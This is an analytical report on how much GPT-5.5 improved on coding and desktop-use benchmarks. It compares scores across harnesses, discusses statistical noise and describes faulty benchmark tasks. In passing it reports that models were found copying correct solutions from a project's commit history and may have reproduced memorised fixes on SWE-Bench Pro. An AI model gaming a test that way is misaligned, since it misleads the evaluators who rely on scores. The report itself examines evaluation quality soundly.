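The engineering was difficult because ChatGPT ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, while the Codex app ran on the user's computer. Sottiaux explained on a podcast, which 龙 summarised in *Codex主管Tibo*, that OpenAI had to move the Codex agent into the cloud cheaply enough to include it in a $20 monthly plan for a huge number of users. ChatGPT Work now runs the Codex harness on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on OpenAI's servers. Sottiaux called the switch between modes temporary and said the aim was to make everything in Codex possible in ChatGPT, and vice versa.

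This gives OpenAI another practical reason to keep one model. The same harness now receives requests both to fix programs and to prepare sales reports, often from the same person, and a coding-only model would suit only some of those requests.

Every's *The Urge to Merge (ChatGPT and Codex)* (2026) described a revolt among power users over the merger. The audience still grew. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, and by October Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 40 million, according to 机器之心. The second figure includes office workers who may never write code, so it is a poor measure of how many programmers use Codex.

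In September OpenAI also began offering the harness to outside developers. Its Agents API lets them build their own agents on a version of the Codex harness that OpenAI runs (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI handles compaction and recovery after a failure.

The merged models were themselves available in Codex for only a short time. OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August for people who sign in with ChatGPT. In mid-September it announced that it would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex on 14 October, less than six months after the model's release. It told Codex users to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra (IT之家, *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线*, 2026). Developers could still use GPT-5.5 through the API, where OpenAI had set no shutdown date for it by mid-November.

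## How much better is GPT-5.5 at coding?

GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the two public coding tests for which OpenAI published all three scores. Its lead over GPT-5.3-Codex, the last specialist coding model, was 5.4 percentage points on one test and 1.8 on the other. An outside tester found a bigger gain on command-line work. But the same model's score can change by more than 5 points when someone else runs the test or uses a different harness, so nobody can state the improvement as a single number.

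### How Terminal-Bench 2.0 works

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether an agent can finish a whole job on the command line. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) presents it as a harder and more carefully checked version of a benchmark from May 2025. Some of the older tasks were unreliable. One involved downloading from YouTube, and a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its bot defences.

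The new set has 89 tasks in fields such as software engineering, security, system administration and scientific computing. As *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes, each task has four parts:

- a written instruction with the goal
- a container, which is an isolated computer environment with the files the agent needs
- a set of tests that check the result automatically
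- a reference solution, which demonstrates one way to do the task.

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models independently, quotes one of the tasks. The agent must train a model on a folder of Yelp reviews with fastText, a lightweight tool for classifying text, and save it as `/app/model.bin`. The model must be smaller than 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on a private set of reviews.

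An agent would probably start by looking at how the reviews are stored and converting them to the format fastText expects. It could then train a first version, test it on held-out reviews, and check the file size. Settings that improve accuracy may also make the file too big. The instruction gives no method for meeting both limits, so the agent may need several rounds of training to find settings that work.

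The scoring is all or nothing, so an agent that delivers a model with the right accuracy in a 151-megabyte file gets no credit. There is also a time limit. In a single run through the benchmark, each of the 89 tasks is worth about 1.1 percentage points.

These tasks are more realistic than the short functions in HumanEval, the 2021 test, but some, such as training a review classifier, are work that many programmers never do. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that the tasks in such tests often differ from what developers do in a terminal, so a high score may not mean an agent is good at routine work.

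### A smaller gain over the specialist

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 75.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, the last Codex model, scored 77.3% in February, according to OpenAI's launch post. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so GPT-5.5 solved roughly 74, GPT-5.4 67 and GPT-5.3-Codex 69.

GPT-5.4, the first merged model, therefore scored 2.2 points lower than GPT-5.3-Codex, the specialist it replaced. The launch post for GPT-5.5 compares the new model only with GPT-5.4, a gain of 7.6 points. Compared with GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 gained 5.4 points, or about five more tasks out of 89, and failed about 24% fewer tasks.

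GPT-5.5's gain of 5.4 points in eleven weeks is respectable, but smaller than the 13.3 points GPT-5.3-Codex gained over GPT-5.2-Codex in about seven weeks. Large gains get harder as a model approaches 100%, particularly when some of the remaining tasks are faulty, as several were in this version.

OpenAI's table also shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 69.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.5%. On these figures, GPT-5.5 led both by more than 13 points, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex was also well ahead of them.

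Vals AI got rather different results when it ran all of these models in the same harness, Terminus 2. This is a simple agent that comes with the benchmark and works with any company's model. GPT-5.5 still came first with 73.2%, but Opus 4.7 was less than 5 points behind at 68.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.4%.

The two competitors did about as well in Vals AI's tests as in OpenAI's table, but GPT-5.5 scored 9.5 points lower, GPT-5.3-Codex about 13 lower and GPT-5.4 about 17 lower. OpenAI ran its tests in what it calls a research environment, which evidently suited its own models much better than Terminus 2 did. This doesn't make OpenAI's scores wrong, since people who use GPT-5.5 in Codex also get a harness that OpenAI built for its models. But much of GPT-5.5's 13-point lead may have come from the set-up.

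Vals AI's results make GPT-5.4, the first merged model, look worse and GPT-5.5 look better. The specialist model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 64.0%, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.4%, a difference of 5.6 points, or five tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 9 points higher than GPT-5.3-Codex and almost 15 points higher than GPT-5.4.

### One model, six scores

Some harnesses help the model more than others. Terminus 2 sends keystrokes to a terminal window and returns what appears there, while Codex CLI adds its instructions for each model. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, a guide by a research group that tracks AI progress, says this is why the leaderboard scores a model and an agent as a pair. It also says some agents set or change the model's reasoning effort in ways that a tester can't detect or correct.

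The same model's score can vary by more than 13 percentage points. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% in OpenAI's test and 64.0% in the coding agent Terminus 2. It scored 74.6% in Mux, another coding agent, according to Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, which reproduces the official leaderboard.

GPT-5.5 has more results because several groups tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version from May 2026. The Terminal-Bench team ran it in two harnesses, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists results for those two and a third harness. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure and one from Anthropic, which used a small harness called mini-SWE-agent.

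| Who ran the test | Harness | GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own set-up | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench team | Codex CLI | 83.4% (± 2.2) |
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | about 81% |
| Terminal-Bench team | Terminus 2 | 78.2% (± 2.4) |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 76.4% |
| Vals AI | Codex | 57.3% |

These scores span 31 points, four times the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's launch table. Without the last row, they still span almost 12 points.

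The two tests in Codex are especially hard to reconcile. The Terminal-Bench team found that GPT-5.5 did about 5 points better in Codex than in Terminus 2, while Vals AI found that it did 19 points worse. A lower reasoning effort setting in Vals AI's Codex test may explain part of this. GPT-5.5 spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds on a task there, less than half the 7 minutes 7 seconds it spent in Terminus 2, but Vals AI does not list the effort setting for either test. The 57.3% score probably doesn't show what GPT-5.5 can do at full effort, though it may be closer to what people get when they install an agent and keep the default settings.

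GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is one of the more stable findings. On version 2.1, the Terminal-Bench team measured 78.2% for GPT-5.5 and 66.1% for Opus 4.7 when both ran in Terminus 2, and 83.4% and 69.7% when each ran in its own company's agent. Those leads of 12 and 14 points are close to what OpenAI reported. Vals AI measured an 8-point lead on the same version.

### Time limits and luck

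A model that works carefully can fail a test by running out of time, especially at xhigh, the slow setting that OpenAI used. Mux developer ibetitsmike (2026) reported in *bench* that GPT-5.5 kept running out of time on Terminal-Bench at xhigh, and switched it to high in Mux's nightly tests while leaving Claude Opus 4.7 at xhigh.

In Vals AI's test on version 2.0, GPT-5.5 took an average of 38 minutes per task, compared with 17 for GPT-5.4 and a little over 8 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If time limits lowered any of the three models' scores, they probably affected GPT-5.5 the most. Vals AI later recorded 7 minutes per task for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1 and did not explain the difference, so either figure may reflect the speed of the servers as much as the model.

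Luck matters too, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of the 89 tasks. The standard deviation of its score, a measure of how much the score typically varies between runs, is then

√(89 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 3.8 tasks, or about 4.2 percentage points.

Real runs vary somewhat less than this because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Repeating the test also reduces the variation. With five attempts at each task, the number specified for the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the same calculation gives about 1.9 points. The leaderboard's margins for GPT-5.5 are similar, at 2.2 and 2.4 points.

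OpenAI published no margins of error and did not say how many times it ran each task. If its scores are about as precise as the leaderboard's, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The 2.2-point drop from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 could then easily be due to chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for GPT-5.5's 5.4-point gain over GPT-5.3-Codex, and even less plausible for its 7.6-point gain over GPT-5.4.

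Small samples are even less reliable. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement (2026)* ran GPT-5.5 in an unmodified Terminus 2 on 36 of the 89 tasks, and the model solved 21 (58.3%). With so few tasks, each is worth almost 3 percentage points, so this result is only weak evidence against Vals AI's 73.2%.

### Faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0

Two weeks after GPT-5.5's release, the Terminal-Bench team published version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine had depended on something on the internet that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one task asked the agent for a PostgreSQL query but tested for Spark SQL, a different dialect, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

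*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, compares 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points after the repairs, but the order of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order). Buchanan led the work on version 2.1, so the team was assessing its own repairs.

Scores on version 2.0 were therefore too low for many agents, but comparisons between agents were still fairly reliable. That is some reassurance about GPT-5.5's lead, though a 5-point gap could change even if the order of 19 agents stayed stable. Running GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on the repaired tasks would show whether it does, but neither model appears on the Terminal-Bench team's leaderboard for version 2.1 or on Vals AI's.

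### Almost no progress on SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is closer to the everyday work of maintaining software. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced it as a harder, more realistic successor to SWE-bench Verified, built from code that models had not yet seen. Each task comes from a real change made to a software project. The model gets the code from before the change and a description of what is needed. Its solution has to pass new tests for the change without breaking anything that already worked. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages.

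OpenAI's three models are almost level here. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8%, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. These published scores match the statement in OpenAI's launch post that GPT-5.5 solves more of these tasks in a single pass than earlier models did. But the gain from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5 is only 1.8 points, or 13 of the 731 tasks. The standard deviation of a score from a single run, calculated as before, is also about 1.8 points, so the gain could be noise.

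On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points, or about 42 tasks. It had trailed GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro.

The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its researchers reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI.

### The asterisk and the audit

OpenAI put an asterisk next to SWE-Bench Pro in its results. The accompanying note in the Chinese edition of the launch post, *GPT‑5.5 登場* (2026), says that AI labs have noticed signs of memorisation on this test. A model whose training data included the real fix from a public project may be able to reproduce it from memory without working out the problem.

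OpenAI did not say which models showed these signs or how many points they gained from it. The note makes every score on the test less certain, including OpenAI's own. It is not a reason to dismiss Claude's lead in particular, although it appears on the one coding test in the table where OpenAI's model lost.

Only two months earlier, in February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had told others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It explained that the older test, SWE-bench Verified, was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on its problems.

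In July OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Codex-based agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the full benchmark). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 to be broken (34.1%).

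The faults were of four kinds:

- Some tests were too strict. They required details that the description never mentioned, so they rejected solutions that worked.
- Some descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests checked and that nobody could reasonably have guessed.
- Some tests checked too little of the requested feature and passed incomplete work.
- Some descriptions were misleading, or contradicted the tests.

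The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

OpenAI blames the way people produced the original code. Programmers on a project discuss a change at length, then write tests for the solution they settled on. They didn't design those tests to judge other solutions to the same problem.

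Not all of the faults lower scores. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but no model could score much more than 70% if every broken task were impossible. Some models must therefore have passed many of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were lenient, or because the models guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the original fix. Roughly 220 broken tasks are enough to create or hide a gap of 42 tasks between two models.

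OpenAI had an interest in discrediting a test on which its model trailed, but others had found problems too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and concluded that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests only accepted class names identical to those in the original code, so a model would have to guess the names or have memorised them. Artificial Analysis, another company that tests models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June. According to The Decoder, the company had found models copying the correct solution from the project's commit history, the record of past changes.

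SWE-Bench Pro is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.5 failed to improve or that Claude Opus 4.7 was better at coding. A test with this many faults could easily miss a real improvement of a few points.

### OpenAI's private tests

Expert-SWE is an internal benchmark that OpenAI can keep secret to prevent models from memorising the answers. It consists of long coding jobs, which OpenAI estimates take humans a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no score for GPT-5.3-Codex or any competitor's model.

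The 20-hour figure is the estimated median time a person would need for the tasks, not the time GPT-5.5 spent on them. Half the tasks should therefore take a person less than 20 hours, perhaps much less. GPT-5.5 could score 73.1% by solving nearly all of the shorter tasks and about half of the longer ones, so the score does not mean that it can finish 73% of tasks that take a person 20 hours.

An unpublished test can still be useful because a model is less likely to have seen the answers. OpenAI also has reason to want an accurate test, since it needs to know whether its training is working. If it used the same tasks and scoring for both models, the 4.6-point gain is reasonable evidence of progress on long jobs.

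Outsiders can't check any of this. They don't know how many tasks there are, who wrote them or how OpenAI decides that a model has succeeded. If there are 100 tasks, the gain is four or five tasks, which could be luck. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.5 on similar work, in which case the score would be a weaker guide to how well it handles unfamiliar code. Two successive audits have found serious faults in public tests that many people had examined, and far fewer people have been able to look for mistakes in a private one.

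Monorepo-Bench, another private test, uses OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report it published at release, explains the procedure. The agent gets a copy of a large internal repository from before a certain change and a description of what the change should do. It edits the files using command-line tools and Python, and must then pass all of the task's hidden tests. The benchmark resembles SWE-Bench Pro, but outsiders have never seen the code, and people wrote the prompts specifically for this test, which should avoid some of the faults of old project descriptions. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's performance as "slightly higher than comparison models".

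Two harder tests in the same document also show little or no progress. In one, models had to debug 41 real problems from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, a median of 50.5%, but OpenAI says this was not a significant improvement on GPT-5.4. In the other, models had to use old code, logs and data to find the causes of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The specialist, GPT-5.3-Codex, did best of the three models, with 5.8%. That is an average of little more than one problem solved, so its lead means very little, but the low scores do show that GPT-5.5 was far from able to replace OpenAI's engineers on their worst bugs.

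### Did merging make coding worse?

Benchmark results conflict on whether programmers lost something when OpenAI stopped training a specialist coding model. The drop from 77.3% to 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a bigger drop reported by Vals AI suggest they may have. Artificial Analysis found the opposite on its Terminal-Bench Hard test and its Coding Index, which combines several results. MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026) and *AA Coding Index* (2026) reproduce the scores as of 7 June.

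| Test | Run by | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | OpenAI | 77.3% | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Vals AI | 64.0% | 58.4% | 73.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Artificial Analysis | 53.0% | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| Coding Index | Artificial Analysis | 53.1 | 57.2 | 59.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 56.8% | 57.7% | 58.6% |

GPT-5.4 is below the specialist in the first two rows and above it in the other three. The five results aren't independent, because the first two rows use the same tasks and the two Artificial Analysis results probably overlap. Still, the evidence doesn't show that GPT-5.4, the first merged model, was generally worse at coding. It may have been worse at some kinds of command-line work, but the harness or chance could also explain its lower results there.

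GPT-5.5 has the highest score in every row. Its lead over GPT-5.3-Codex ranges from 1.8 to 9.2 points, and the smallest lead is on the test with the most serious documented faults. A lead of five or more points is a fair estimate for tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. For ordinary maintenance work, the published scores support a small improvement at most.

The choice of test can affect a coding score as much as the choice of model. The Decoder reported that Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points in Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a newer test, DeepSWE, even though the model hadn't changed. That moved it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73 points, and left it one point behind Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.

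GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's run of SWE-Bench Pro, about half of the 58.6% OpenAI reported. The gap is too large to be chance. The two companies must have used different tasks, settings or scoring, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

None of these tests measures whether a programmer would want to keep the code. OpenAI's launch post quotes early testers who praised GPT-5.5's grasp of large systems, but it gives no figure for how often reviewers preferred the model's changes to those of GPT-5.3-Codex.

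### Newer models and harder tests

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overtook GPT-5.5 within three months. On 9 July 2026, Sol scored 80 on the revised Coding Agent Index, compared with 76 for GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). The index covers DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA. Sol ranked first on all three, tied with Grok 4.5 on SWE-Atlas-QnA. OpenAI put Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 at 2.8 points.

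The smaller versions of GPT-5.6 may matter more to people who pay for their own use. Terra, the middle size, scored 77 and Luna, the smallest, scored 75, so the cheapest model came within a point of GPT-5.5, the previous flagship. Sol, Terra and Luna all ran at "max", a new effort level, while GPT-5.5 had run at xhigh, and this difference may explain some of Sol's four-point gain.

OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for the two models are almost the same, with R&D World listing 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0% for GPT-5.5. Sol reached 91.9% in "Ultra" mode, which divides the work among several agents. Vals AI measured a much larger difference, with 85.8% for Sol and 76.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's set-up may already have brought out nearly all of GPT-5.5's ability, leaving Sol little room to do better on this test.

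By 1 October, GPT-5.5 had fallen to sixteenth place in Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 87.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 87.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% in Codex CLI, plus or minus 1.8 points, on the leaderboard reproduced in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Scores this close together near the top of the scale no longer show which of the best models is better.

The benchmark's makers responded with Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of 74 harder tasks. Besides code, agents may have to produce engineering drawings, musical scores or formal mathematical proofs, and some tasks need graphics processors or several networked machines. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had the best initial score at 34.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.1%. The gap between the two Claude models was 12.7 points, up from 4.9 on version 2.1. The 5.4-point gap between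 GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 might also have widened, but the published results for version 3.0 include neither model.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed, with an eight-hour limit for every task, which the best models rarely reach. The longer limit deals with the problem GPT-5.5 had at xhigh, where an agent could fail because it was slow. The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight others, including two that every model in the latest generation had solved on all five attempts.

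Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on version 4.0, with a margin of 3.1 points, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. That is nearly double the best early score on version 3.0, but the new time limit and the repairs make the two scores hard to compare. The team has since moved on to version 4.1 and plans to keep revising the tasks, changing the version number whenever models need to be retested. Snorkel AI's list for version 4.0 includes OpenAI models from GPT-5.6 onwards, but not GPT-5.5.

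## How well does GPT-5.5 operate a computer?

GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, the best-known test of operating a desktop computer. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, and the usually quoted human score is 72.4%. But most of the tasks take a person only a couple of minutes. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks on a harder test from June 2026, where the median task takes about 1.6 hours.

GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex is also smaller than it first appears, because OpenAI raised its score for GPT-5.3-Codex by more than nine points after giving that model sharper screenshots.

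### From screenshot to score

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original benchmark, a set of 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks use real programs, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. The researchers found many of the tasks on forums and how-to sites, and wrote others to cover work that involves several programs.

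A run goes like this:

1. A script starts a virtual machine from a saved copy and opens whatever the task needs. Many tasks begin in the middle of a job, with a document already on the screen.
2. The model receives the instruction and a screenshot of the desktop, which is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high.
3. It returns an action as a line of code. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top.
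4. The usual loop of actions and new screenshots continues until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.
5. Another script inspects the final state of the machine, such as a saved file or the browser's cookies, and gives a score.

Declaring a task impossible is sometimes the right answer, since 30 of the tasks request something the software can't do.

Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark, describes a typical task. The image editor GIMP is open with a two-layer picture, and the user wants the background layer filled with green and the other layer left unchanged. The model might click the background in the list of layers, set the current colour to green and choose the fill command. If the first click lands one row too high, the fill may cover the other layer instead. The score depends only on the result, so a model could also pass by using a script. The task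 needs at least six actions, which is the median for the benchmark. About 12% of tasks need more than 20.

OSWorld's original checks could reject a reasonable shade of green. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld fixed more than 300 reported faults in the benchmark. About ten people worked on it for roughly two months. Some websites had changed their layout or started blocking automated visitors, some instructions had several sensible readings, and some checks rejected correct work. The new version accepts a range of shades and ignores harmless differences in spreadsheets, such as a missing dollar sign. It also runs on Amazon's cloud, where testers can use up to 50 virtual machines at once and finish in minutes.

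XLANG Lab wrote that its OSWorld-Verified update mostly changed the checks and left the instructions alone where possible. Epoch AI found that the update altered most of the instructions, and that another 10% had changed since then. OSWorld-Verified scores from different months may therefore come from slightly different tests.

### What the human score means

The human score of 72.4% comes from the original 2024 study. Xie and colleagues gave the tasks to computer science students who had basic computer skills but had never used these programs. The median task took them 112 seconds. They completed about 85% of the tasks that took under a minute, but half of those that took more than three minutes.

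GPT-5.5 took the repaired benchmark, but XLANG Lab did not retest people on it and instead carried over the students' score from the faulty version. Bad instructions or checks that had not yet been fixed probably caused some of the students' failures.

GPT-5.5's higher score means it can complete more short desktop tasks than a computer-literate person who is new to the software. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better than someone who edits pictures or spreadsheets for a living, because the study didn't test anyone like that. The score also doesn't measure performance on longer jobs, where one mistake can spoil an hour's work.

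### Sharper screenshots and a nine-point jump

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified. A month later, in a footnote to the GPT-5.4 announcement, OpenAI revised the score to 74.0%. The model was the same, but a new API setting had preserved the original resolution of its screenshots.

| Model | February 2026 | March or April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 47.3% |
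| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 78.7% |

Resolution matters so much because it affects what the model can read and how accurately it can click. Suppose the software halves the width and height of a screenshot before the model receives it. A button 24 pixels wide becomes 12 pixels wide, and small text may be unreadable. If the model misjudges a position by one pixel in the smaller image, the click lands two pixels off on the real screen. OpenAI did not say how much it had been shrinking the screenshots. The new setting accepts images of up to 10.24 million pixels, about five times as many as on OSWorld's screen.

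Xie and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2024 with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. When it worked from screenshots alone, its success rate rose with screenshot resolution, although they tested this on only a tenth of the tasks. They also examined 550 failures from their experiments and found misplaced clicks in more than three quarters of them.

GPT-5.2's score rose by almost as much as GPT-5.3-Codex's, probably for the same reason, though OpenAI's footnote covers only the Codex model. GPT-5.3-Codex led GPT-5.2 by 26.8 points in February and 26.7 in March, so comparing the two within either month gives nearly the same result.

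Using GPT-5.3-Codex's February score overstates how much the newer models improved. GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex is 10.3 points with that score but only 1.0 point with the corrected one, and GPT-5.5's lead falls from 14.0 points to 4.7. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first main model with computer use built in, but GPT-5.3-Codex was already almost as good at it. The merger therefore brought the ability into the main model but improved it very little on this test.

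GPT-5.5 scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.4, but the change of setting made two and a half times as much difference. Testers usually run 361 tasks, because the other eight need a Google account, so 3.7 points is about 13 tasks. OpenAI gave no margin of error. If it ran each model once, chance could typically move the gap between the models by up to 3 points, by the same calculation as for the coding tests. GPT-5.5 is probably a little better than GPT-5.4 here, but the evidence is not strong.

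Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.0% in OpenAI's table, which is two or three tasks behind GPT-5.5. That is effectively a tie.

### Where did the gain come from?

A model could improve at using a computer because it sees the screen better, plans better or writes better scripts. Three other tests in OpenAI's announcements help to narrow this down:

- MMMU Pro tests how well a model understands and reasons about images.
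- Toolathlon tests jobs that involve several real tools. In one, the agent has to read emails, download students' assignments from them, upload and grade the work, and enter the marks in a spreadsheet.
- MCP Atlas, from Scale AI, tests the use of outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain (points) |
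|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 75.0% | 78.7% | 3.7 |
| MMMU Pro, without tools | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0 |
| MMMU Pro, with tools | 82.1% | 83.2% | 1.1 |
| Toolathlon | 54.6% | 55.6% | 1.0 |
| MCP Atlas | 70.6% | 75.3% | 4.7 |

The unchanged score on MMMU Pro suggests that GPT-5.5 did not get noticeably better at understanding images. It could still have become better at placing clicks, a different skill from answering questions about a picture.

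Tool use improved by 1 point on one test and by almost 5 on the other, MCP Atlas. The MCP Atlas gain is measured against a GPT-5.4 score of 70.6%, which comes from Scale AI's results after an April update to the benchmark. OpenAI first reported 67.2% for GPT-5.4. Comparing GPT-5.5 with that older figure gives a gain of 8.1 points, but 3.4 of those points come from the change in GPT-5.4's score. Claude Opus 4.7 (79.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.2%) both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on this test.

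Better coding is another plausible source of the improvement. Epoch AI classified every OSWorld task and found that about 15% need only a terminal. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. One task, for instance, is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but a model can find the file and fill the cells with a few lines of Python. Being better at programming therefore helps with almost half of the benchmark, and GPT-5.5 had improved on GPT-5.4 at command-line work.

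OpenAI did not break down GPT-5.5's OSWorld score by type of task. If most of the gain came from tasks that scripts can solve, the model's skill with a mouse may have barely changed.

### Other faults in OSWorld

Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36, had serious errors. That is nearly three times the difference between GPT-5.5's and GPT-5.4's scores, measured in tasks.

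Some of the checks are too easy to pass. In one task, the user wants to zoom out a little from a spreadsheet set to 260%. The script only checks that the zoom has gone down, so a model that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. Other checks are too strict. A request for rental cars in Boston gives only the dates, but the check also requires a pick-up and return time of noon.

Roughly another tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes. Many instructions are also vague. For example, Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether an instruction to align a text box on a slide meant moving the box or the text inside it. Guessing what a user wants is a useful skill, but a test of computer use should be able to separate it from the ability to work the software.

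These faults affect every model, so they don't erase a difference of 30 or 40 points, but it is unwise to read much into one of three or four.

### Computer use in Codex

According to OpenAI's launch post, GPT-5.5 could operate other programs through the screen from within Codex. In March, OpenAI had released an experimental Codex add-on called Playwright (Interactive), named after a library that controls web browsers from code. GPT-5.4 had used it to playtest its theme-park game. Such testing helps programmers because a page can pass all its automated tests and still have a button hidden behind a picture.

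The launch post gives no success rates for any of this in Codex, and OpenAI published no GPT-5.5 scores for the two browser tests it had used in March. GPT-5.4 had scored 67.3% on one of them, WebArena-Verified, which was only 1.9 points above GPT-5.2. It had gained almost 28 points on desktop tasks, so progress there evidently doesn't guarantee similar progress in the browser.

Customers' results can look better than the benchmarks. One customer OpenAI quoted tried GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association websites and reported success on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with 73 to 79% for earlier computer-use models. The work was repetitive and the customer had chosen it for automation, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar jobs.

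### Asking before acting

An agent that operates a computer can buy things, send messages and delete files. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 says the company trained the model to follow two policies on when to stop and ask for approval. OpenAI writes one, which covers high-risk actions. Developers can write the other, which might require approval for every payment or only for those over a certain amount. The model receives both policies as instructions, so OpenAI can change its own quickly without retraining the model.

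The system card reports three tests, on which 1.00 is a perfect score:

| Type of action | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| High-stakes communication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| General confirmations | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

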